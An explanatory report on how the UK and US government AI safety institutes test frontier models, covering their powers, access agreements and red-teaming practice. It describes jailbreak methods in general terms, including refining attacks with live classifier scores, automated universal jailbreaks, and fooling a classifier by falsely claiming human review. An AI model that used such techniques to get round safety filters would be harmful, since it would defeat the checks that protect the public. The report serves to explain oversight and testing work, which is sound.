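# Government AI safety institutes as reviewers, advisers or adjudicators of frontier models

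## The two institutes and the three roles they could play

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test the most capable AI models, often before their developers release them. Both began in 2023, and both depend on agreements that a developer may decline or leave. Their staff look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and for ways around developers' safeguards. It is less settled what happens after they find a problem. Being able to find a fault in a product does not give a government the power to keep it off the market, and governments have usually needed a law to create that power.

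### Models and the claims developers make about them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Much of the difficulty comes from its being general-purpose. A model good enough at programming to repair a company's software is probably also good enough to find security holes in it, and a developer can't easily sell one skill without the other. Developers therefore add safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check who holds an account.

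A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, with its safeguards, is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company wants to sell the public access to a model, and claims that the model won't give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The claim could be true because the model can't produce the necessary information, or because the safeguards keep users from getting it. A tester would check the first possibility by switching the safeguards off and seeing what the model produces. To check the second, the tester would leave them on and look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

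A safety case makes the same sort of claim, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, through a structured argument with evidence attached. Engineers in the nuclear and offshore oil industries have written safety cases for decades. The company in the example might argue that its filters block nearly all questions about weapons, and that its staff quickly spot and close any account that gets past the filters. Each half needs its own evidence, and a reader can see how much of the argument is undermined if one piece of evidence fails. If an outside tester finds a jailbreak that works on weapons questions, the argument depends entirely on how fast the staff close accounts.

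System cards, in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release, are looser. The developer chooses what to include, and the format doesn't require an argument from the evidence to a conclusion. System cards are also one of the places where the public learns what government testers found. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI discovered, and none from CAISI.

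### Why a government would test before release

One reason is that the developer otherwise evaluates its own model. It has spent a great deal on the model, wants to sell it, and chooses the tests. A private testing firm could correct for some of that. But a government also has knowledge that no private tester can obtain, because much of the knowledge about building weapons or attacking networks is secret. A company may have no safe way to check whether its model's answer about a nerve agent is correct. In the US, a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) is supposed to provide that expertise. According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that includes CAISI, the taskforce brings together experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes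 of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies.

Timing also matters, because some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can then download the model and run it without its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private, so they can withdraw a model or tighten its filters later, but open models later reach similar abilities. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber skills as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that learns in April what the best closed model can do to a hospital's network therefore has perhaps until autumn before anyone can download a model with the same ability. Testing before release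 adds a few weeks to this shrinking period of warning.

Testing also has drawbacks. It takes time, it can make a product seem more officially endorsed than a few weeks of work justify, and it brings commercial decisions closer to politicians. How much these drawbacks matter depends heavily on what the testing body is allowed to do with its results.

### Reviewer, adviser, adjudicator

A reviewer examines a safety claim and reports what it finds. An adviser also recommends what to do, but leaves the decision to someone else. An adjudicator decides whether to accept the claim, and if it rejects the claim, the developer may not release the model. Official language may say that an agency "assesses", "vets" or "clears" a model in any of these roles, so four plainer questions help to tell the roles apart.

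1. Must the developer submit the model?
2. Who sets the standard that the model has to meet?
3. Does the verdict bind?
4. Does the body owe the developer reasons, and can the developer appeal?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meets every condition for being an adjudicator when it reviews new drugs. Companies must submit their drugs to it because federal law forbids selling a new drug without an approved application. Congress sets the standard, and the FDA fills in the detail through regulations. The company has to show that the drug is safe for its intended use and supply "substantial evidence" that it works, which normally means controlled trials. The FDA's decision is binding, since a refusal keeps the drug off the market. If the FDA doesn't approve an application, it has to send the company a letter explaining what is wrong. The company can then fix the problems and resubmit,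 or ask for a hearing and eventually take a final refusal to a federal appeals court.

The same process also includes advisers. For difficult drugs, the FDA convenes a committee of outside experts, who study the evidence and vote in public. In November 2020, one of these committees voted heavily against aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, but the FDA approved it the following June. The committee had expertise, full access to the data and a public platform, but its vote did not determine the outcome.

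Cars are a messier case, and perhaps a more useful one. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, compares AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, shares the results and sets national standards. American carmakers certify their own cars, so a new model needs no approval before it goes on sale. The agency can order a recall afterwards if a car breaks the standards or turns out to have a dangerous defect. Its star ratings for crash safety are purely a form of review, because a carmaker may go on selling a car with two stars. So a body can be a reviewer for one purpose and have binding powers for another, and it can matter a good deal without approving products before they go on sale.

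The four answers also affect one another. If submission is voluntary, even a binding verdict is much less effective, because a developer that expects to fail can decline to submit its model. If the developer writes the standard, the tester can only report whether the developer met it, which is worth knowing but doesn't establish whether the model is safe.

### The British institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, launched it as the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, rather than bias or freedom of speech.

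The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of the ministry, not a separate regulator. Its stated mission is to equip governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced ...". Its listed tasks include monitoring AI development, evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and researching safeguards and ways to keep AI systems under control. It also works with developers, informs policymakers and shares findings with allied governments. The list does not include approving or refusing models.

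### The American institute

The US body has had three names in three years. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which led to a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. For a while, both countries had an "AISI". NIST specialises in measurement and is not a regulator. Industry mostly adopts its standards by choice.

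After Donald Trump returned to office, the institute narrowly escaped deep cuts. In May 2025 Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported a plan to rename it but keep the word "safety". On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to MeriTalk, Lutnick complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and pledged that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint was an odd one to make about this office, since companies had worked with it voluntarily from the start. Lutnick also promised that the center would keep evaluating commercial systems for national security.

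The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), arrived in the autumn of 2026. That date has to be inferred. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that on 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" across the government. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA explainer that the agency has since retitled to comply, gives the order's number as 14434. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that agencies had to make the change in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, and that the order came about a week after Trump pitched the term at the United Nations. NIST's main page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), has a modification date of 30 September, one day after the order.

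The center's new name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a story about a planned change in whom some of its officials report to. By 24 November the center was using the name itself in a request for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("Uplift" is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it.) A name containing "Super Intelligence" is unlikely to predate Trump's speech, so the change almost certainly happened in late September or the first days of October. The order can't fully explain the new name. Swapping the two words would have produced a Center for Super Intelligence Standards and Innovation, so somebody evidently decided to rearrange the rest. The older short form, CAISI, still appears on the center's own page.

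The list of duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the one that the Commerce Department issued in June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center is to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its remit covers assessing both American and foreign systems, including Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. It also looks for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems.

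The center's last duty is to represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, and help secure US "dominance" of international standards. A measurement office can do this easily, but an adjudicator would have a serious conflict of interest, because the same people would be judging an industry and promoting it. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both regulated and promoted nuclear power.

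### Money and staff

Published comparisons of the two institutes' budgets differ. In July 2026 Transformer put CAISI's budget at about $15 million for the year and AISI's at almost six times as much. In November ABC News put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

A loan explains most of the gap. Transformer started from the same $10 million congressional appropriation and added $5 million, half of a loan that CAISI receives over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and almost six times $15 million is a little under $90 million, so the sources nearly agree about Britain. The remaining difference could come from rounding, or from the exchange rate, since AISI's budget is in pounds. AISI's home page describes its funding as "substantial" but gives no amount,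 so the range of $80 million to $90 million a year is inferred from two press reports and is not an official figure.

$15 million is the better guide to what CAISI can spend in 2026, but $10 million is the better guide to what it can count on, because the loan runs out and loans normally have to be repaid.

The difference in staff is smaller. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many people as CAISI, and the AI Security Institute reports over 100 technical staff. Those figures suggest roughly 30 people at CAISI, but this is a loose estimate because the ratio covers all staff and the British figure covers only technical staff. The funding and staff ratios together imply that AISI has somewhat less than twice as much money per person. Some of the extra money presumably pays for the large amount of computing power needed to test frontier models. The quality of CAISI's staff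 doesn't seem to be its weakness. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely seen as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

### How the four questions come out on paper

Whatever their funding, the two institutes seem to have similar legal powers, and neither can require a developer to submit a model. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, did not change this in the US (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that the order "encourages" developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days.

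Neither institute's remit includes a standard that models must pass. CAISI develops guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards, while AISI's task is to build understanding. Their findings are also not binding. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. AISI has no direct regulatory powers. The US government temporarily blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, but it used the Commerce Department's export controls, and CAISI had only a peripheral part in the decision.

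Reasons and appeal remain, but they hardly arise where there is no verdict to contest. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, ends with a clause under which it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. Presidents put that clause in nearly every executive order, so it is not evidence of their views on AI. But because of it, a developer unhappy with how officials had handled its model could not rely on the order to demand an explanation, though other laws might help.

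On paper, then, both institutes are reviewers. Neither remit stops them from advising, which they can do without a statute. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, so the institute's findings can reach the prime minister through her, whether or not anyone has a duty to act on them.

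## What the access agreements give and withhold

Neither institute appears to have published the full text of a testing agreement with a developer. Outsiders have to piece the terms together from official announcements, one slide that NIST showed its outside advisory committee, three short British memoranda and what the companies have chosen to disclose. The terms matter because a tester can vouch only for what it had access to. A tester given a week with a finished chatbot can support much narrower claims than one given three months with the same model, with its filters switched off and their designers available to answer questions.

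### Promises first, terms later

In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. At the Bletchley summit that November, a group of governments and leading developers agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The agreement had no deadlines and no legal force.

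Developers and the British institute soon disagreed about what "early or priority access" meant. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers were asking the institute which tests it planned, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a risk. In April Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute a model before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. It's hard to say whether anyone had broken a promise, because the phrase is so vague that a developer could hand over a model on launch day and argue that it had complied.

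That summer, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

### The American agreements

The US institute announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Both were memoranda of understanding, which record what the parties intend to do. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* states the central term: the institute would receive access to "major new models" from each company before and after public release. The announcement doesn't define "major" or give a minimum number of days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial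 Intelligence* (2026) points out two other weaknesses: the agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests, and they didn't include every frontier company.

The Trump administration later renegotiated the agreements. A government spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Officials said the changes reflected the commerce secretary's instructions to CAISI and the president's AI Action Plan, but apparently did not say which clauses had changed. Given those instructions, a tighter focus on national security is a reasonable guess.

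The most informative public source on the terms is a single slide from March 2026. According to the slide (NIST, 2026), CAISI's memoranda give it "privileged access" to models before and after deployment, confidential sharing of test results, and a waiver of the terms of service so that its staff can jailbreak the model and probe it for security problems. The number of agreements in force that month is uncertain, because the slide lists "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA" (the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing). Either all three are with developers, in which case one was unannounced at the time, or three is the total, which leaves only one developer although two agreements with developers had been announced.

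On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before public release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

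Secondary accounts make some of this sound firmer than it is. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the three companies agreed to supply models with limited or absent guardrails, and that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted similar terms in 2024. But NIST wrote only that developers "frequently" provide such models. A developer could stop this practice without breaking any publicly known term.

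Microsoft's own description emphasizes research, while the government's emphasized early access. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) covers the company's new agreements with both institutes. With CAISI, Microsoft would develop better ways to attack and stress-test AI systems, including shared datasets and workflows. With AISI, it would study dangerous capabilities, the safeguards against them and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. The description also includes testing of Microsoft's frontier models, but no commitment to hand them over before release. Both descriptions may be accurate, but only the contract would show how much early access Microsoft has promised.

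*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 11 May that the Commerce Department had taken down its announcement. The link first led to an error page and later to CAISI's website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. Deleting a press release doesn't cancel an agreement, and Transformer reported in July that CAISI was still testing frontier models. The text survives in NIST's version, but the deletion removed an official copy of the main public evidence of the agreements' terms.

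### The British memoranda

Britain has published more text. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent ministry, signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The memoranda deal largely with public services, science and infrastructure, and each has a few lines on AISI.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) says the two sides will continue their existing research collaboration through AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is looser, saying that the collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. Neither document sets terms for testing a model. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) has the strongest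 wording, promising AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", but it does not mention release dates or say who else would get access.

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. They also leave any binding agreements unaffected. This wording is routine and doesn't prove that such agreements exist, but it allows separate contracts on matters such as confidentiality.

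AISI also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and research on monitoring models' reasoning and on AI's economic effects. Fortune (2025) adds a third subject, the social and emotional impact of AI systems. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the research as an expansion of an existing testing partnership. The institute and the company had already worked together for about two years, so the date of a published memorandum does not reliably indicate when access began.

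### Which version, and how early

None of these documents fixes how long before release a tester must receive a model, so the best evidence comes from practice. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, in July and of GPT-5 in August. That gave AISI perhaps two or three months, and the two teams met about once a week. But AISI was working on prototypes. When it found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the system and the testing started again.

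CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent went differently. Early access helped its staff learn how the system was built, but they red-teamed it (deliberately attacked it to expose weaknesses) after release, so the findings applied to a product the public was already using.

Testing an early version leaves time for repairs, but the results may no longer hold for the model that ships. If AISI breaks a filter in May and the developer replaces it in July, AISI can't say much about the new filter unless it tests again. Testing a nearly finished version gives results that apply to the actual product, but a serious repair would then delay the launch. The federal government seems to prefer testing nearly finished versions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported on a separate voluntary framework that officials presented to companies that August,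 with a review of up to 30 days. The administration hasn't published it, but officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible.

### Safeguards off, and a look inside

Ordinary users who try to jailbreak a model usually violate its terms of service, and the company may ban them. The waiver in CAISI's memoranda removes that risk for its testers. It does not by itself require a company to switch off the model's safeguards, and a tester who can't get past the model's refusals can't test the claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

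OpenAI and Anthropic have both gone well beyond a waiver by giving testers "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions without the usual trained refusals. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. AISI still had some access of this kind in the summer of 2026. Nolan reports that it turned off key cyber-safety filters while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

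The companies also shared information that an attacker wouldn't have. Anthropic gave testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and live scores from its classifiers, the programs that decide whether a text is dangerous. An outside attacker sees only whether a message got through, but a tester with the scores can see when a small change in wording brings a blocked message closer to getting through, and can make more changes like it. OpenAI shared its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also turned off account bans for the AI Security Institute. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this depth of access as necessary for the work.

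Deeper access makes testers better at finding faults, but it also makes it harder to tell how much risk those faults pose in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledged that AISI found some failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to find. A jailbreak found with this access shows that a vulnerability exists, but not that a malicious user would have found it before losing their account.

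The reassuring findings need the same care. Towards the end of the 2025 work, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to build an attack that beat OpenAI's whole moderation system, and it set off many automatic warnings while doing so. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably catch a real attacker doing this and eventually lead to a ban. That seems plausible, but bans were turned off during the test, so the conclusion depends on the number of warnings and the assumption that OpenAI would act on them in time.

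Neither company mentions giving the institutes a model's weights or training data. Testers therefore have to trust the developer on basic points, such as that the unprotected version is as capable as the one on sale and that the filters they attacked are the ones customers will get. A company can also limit what testers conclude by sharing information about some safeguards but not others. If it lets outside testers examine its filters but keeps its account-enforcement records private, they can confirm that the filters usually work but can say almost nothing about how quickly staff close suspicious accounts.

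### Who owns and publishes the results

None of the published texts settles who owns the results of a test. The closest thing to a term on publishing them is the phrase "confidential sharing of evaluation results" on the NIST slide. The slide gives two purposes for the sharing, neither of which is to inform the public: to improve safeguards and to develop better evaluation methods.

The agreements can't have ruled out publication entirely, because the two institutes released joint reports in late 2024 on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. It is unclear whether a developer may edit or veto such a report. A developer's consent may not be enough for publication, since the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer. AISI and Google DeepMind plan joint publications, but these concern shared research topics rather than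 whether a new Gemini model is safe.

Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing an unfixed security flaw would show criminals how to exploit it. When CAISI found a way to take over a computer session run by ChatGPT Agent, it told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day.

The case for keeping a finding secret weakens once the developer has fixed the problem, and it is weakest when the developer decides not to fix it. Secrecy then keeps the finding from people who could have acted on it, such as a hospital choosing software or a competitor with the same weakness. In one attack described in Anthropic's account, government testers found they could get a text past an early classifier by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed it. The same attack might well work on other companies' filters. Anthropic chose to patch the weakness and later describe it in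 public, but no published term required it to.

### How either side can leave

The agreements seem easy to leave. The Google DeepMind memorandum expires after 36 months, and DSIT included no notice period or penalty for ending it sooner. The other two British memoranda have no end date. No known American term prevents a developer from withholding its next model, and the institutes are equally free to stop testing. In the autumn of 2026, for example, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model to AISI, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report that Washington had asked developers to hold models back from Britain and then reversed its position.

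The rules for handling the information afterwards are less clear. Companies commonly insist on binding confidentiality agreements before they share trade secrets, and the British memoranda allow for such contracts. If such contracts exist, the obligations are unequal, because a developer could end a tester's access at any time, while the tester would still have to keep what it had already seen confidential.

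### How the testers share the work

CAISI chairs TRAINS, the taskforce that supplies it with other agencies' national security expertise. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* dates the group to November 2024. Its founding members included the Pentagon's chief AI office and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The taskforce covers subjects ranging from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. Members share experts and equipment, write new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. Pacific Northwest, one of the laboratories, welcomed the taskforce as a chance for AI safety experts to evaluate models before deployment (PNNL, 2024).

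The taskforce also aims to distribute findings to partners in the national security community "for use in their mission space", according to slides from NIST. So a result withheld from the public can still reach, say, the officials who defend federal networks. The quoted phrase is broad enough to cover offensive uses as well. A developer that supplies an unprotected model can't tell from any public document which agencies will study it or for what purpose. When testing is classified, a company's engineers may also lack the clearance to read a finding about their own product.

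Cooperation with Britain rests on a memorandum that the two governments signed in April 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* presented it as following through on the commitments made at Bletchley. According to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, the institutes would test models jointly and exchange research, staff and access to models. Sharing model access presumably needs the developer's permission. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet case, test results are all that AISI is known to have passed to the Americans.

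The partnership outlasted the change of American president. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) partly credits AISI for the agency's research and evaluations with the two companies, and CAISI still listed the British institute as a partner in March 2026. In OpenAI's case, AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse while CAISI looked for conventional security holes in ChatGPT Agent. This division saves effort, but it also means that only one government team may have examined each part of a developer's product, even when the developer's announcement names two.

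### Who falls outside

The American announcements cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta, Amazon or Nvidia, which also build large models. The British list is harder to compile because AISI can work with a company for years before a memorandum appears, but neither Meta nor xAI has signed any of the memoranda described here.

Other promises partly fill the gap. Meta and Nvidia attended the August meeting on the federal framework, and Nolan reports that the companies there agreed to it. But a mix of officials will run the framework's reviews, with no single agency in charge, so agreeing to it doesn't necessarily give CAISI access to a model. Both companies also joined a White House accord in September, along with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports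 that the six have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place a month later. These pledges are voluntary too. Microsoft has agreements with both institutes but is not one of the six signatories.

Open-weight models are the largest gap. The August framework reportedly covers only closed models, and Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit one. Some of these companies worry that customers will switch to closed products that seem to have government approval. None of the announced agreements covers Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers whose open releases most worry US officials.

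Once the weights are public, though, neither institute needs an agreement. Their staff can test the model for as long as they like, and no company has a right to keep the results confidential. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes how CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public benchmarks and a test of its own, and the AI Action Plan directs the government to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate. It is rather perverse that CAISI can speak more freely about models it had no chance to influence than about those whose developers gave it early access.

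The 2024 agreements tied access to public release, so they set no date for access to a model that a company uses only for its own research. In practice, CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but no published term requires a developer to tell either institute that such a model exists.

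## How a pre-deployment test is run and what it can show

When a developer hands over a model, the institute may have only a week or so to examine it. No test could cover everything a general-purpose model might do for all its possible users, so what a test can show depends heavily on choices the testers make before they begin.

### Choosing the risks

Testers usually start from a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how, and where an AI model would help them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper by practitioners with examples from cybersecurity, treats this as the first step in designing a test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question as what a particular actor could accomplish with the model's help, or sometimes what the model could accomplish itself. The choice of actor matters because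 a model that teaches an expert hacker nothing may still make a novice competent.

Suppose testers worry that a model could help a criminal gang lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. The gang has to get into the network, move between machines, find the records and encrypt them before anyone notices. Testers can build a task for each step and then a longer task that combines all the steps. The longer task matters because a model that does well on most steps but always gets stuck on one may not help the gang much.

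According to NIST, CAISI runs automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, in addition to its work on cyber, chemical and biological dangers. It also tests how well AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps by themselves) withstand new kinds of attack. The institutes have to choose which models to test as well as which risks to test for. In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models of the time. This is a sensible way to find new dangers early, but it leaves out weaker models whose safeguards may be worse.

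### Receiving the model

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, testers send the model questions and read its answers. Sometimes they can also read its written reasoning or test it with the filters off. Grey-box access adds partial information about the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets testers see and change all of the model's internal calculations. On this scale, the live classifier scores that Anthropic shared with testers in 2025 count as grey-box access.

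Deeper access lets testers learn more from fewer attempts. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who can only read its answers will probably never see that one. Access to the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs may let the tester notice that the dangerous answer is possible.

Time is often the tighter limit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. But outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less, according to Charnock and colleagues, and AISI was one of the testers of Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, testers can find obvious weaknesses with their existing tools, but they usually can't design new tests or rerun tests that went wrong. Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* noted that the institutes' 2024 evaluation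 of Anthropic's model had been short of time and resources, and that real users would probably find more ways around the safeguards.

A longer window also gives the developer more time to change the model before release, which Charnock and colleagues list as a drawback of a 20-day period. UK AISI reports that the models it tested for misalignment (a model's failure to act as its developers intend) included a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

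### Measuring what the model can do

Testers usually measure dangerous abilities with the safeguards off. When the model can run code, they put it in a sandbox, which UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* defines as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. The simplest tests are lists of questions that a program marks. To test hacking, AISI uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. It also uses cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks.

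Standard tests cap the computing power an agent may use, and the cap affects the result. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the caps changed how capable the models appeared, how hard a task they could solve and how fast the field seemed to be moving. So a model may fail a task only because the cap was too low.

A success is more informative than a failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a completed task proves the model has the ability, and so sets a lower bound on what it can do. It's less clear whether the ability will carry over to another setting, such as a real company's network with security staff watching it.

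### Attacking the safeguards and checking the repairs

The testers then switch the safeguards on and look for jailbreaks, both by hand and with automated searches. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique that produces "universal" jailbreaks of the best-defended systems, meaning jailbreaks that work across many requests. The testers also have to check the quality of the answers they extract, because a jailbroken model may still give instructions that wouldn't work.

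Raconteur, a business magazine, reported that every model AISI had tested was vulnerable to jailbreaks. It's therefore more useful to know how many hours of skilled work a jailbreak took, and whether the same method works on other dangerous requests, than whether one exists.

When the testers find a problem, they need to give the developer enough detail to reproduce it. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have explored how far the software industry's system for reporting security flaws could be adapted for this. The system doesn't fit AI models perfectly, because a programmer can often fix an ordinary bug by changing a few lines of code, while a model's refusals come from training rather than any single line. The developer might instead retrain the model, add a filter or watch for accounts that behave in a certain way.

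After the repair, the testers try the old attack again. If it fails, they also need to try variations, because the developer may have blocked one wording without fixing the underlying weakness. In AISI's 2025 work with OpenAI, this cycle of attack and repair ran for months. Testing can also continue after launch. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* committed the institute from the beginning to assessing models before and after deployment.

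### What 300 failures prove

A single working jailbreak refutes a developer's claim that nobody can bypass its model's safeguards. Failed attempts can't prove the claim, however many there are, but they do support a weaker one, and it's possible to work out how much weaker.

Call the chance that a single attempt succeeds p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run of n failures would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives

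p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 failures and no successes, the bound is 0.99%, so the testers can say only that the success rate is probably below about 1%.

A 1% success rate is high for a product with millions of users. At that rate, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. To support a claim that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, testers would need to see about three million attempts fail in a row.

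Even the 1% figure is too low if the attempts aren't independent, and they usually aren't. For example, the 300 attempts might consist of 10 ideas, each worded in 30 ways, with all the wordings of an idea succeeding or failing together. The testers would then have only 10 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 26%.

Attackers can also learn from each blocked message, so their chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next. Once someone posts a working method online, success may be close to certain for anyone who copies it before the developer reacts. A formula with one fixed value of p can't describe this. The 300 failures are evidence about the methods these testers tried in the time they had, and don't cover a patient attacker with a new idea.

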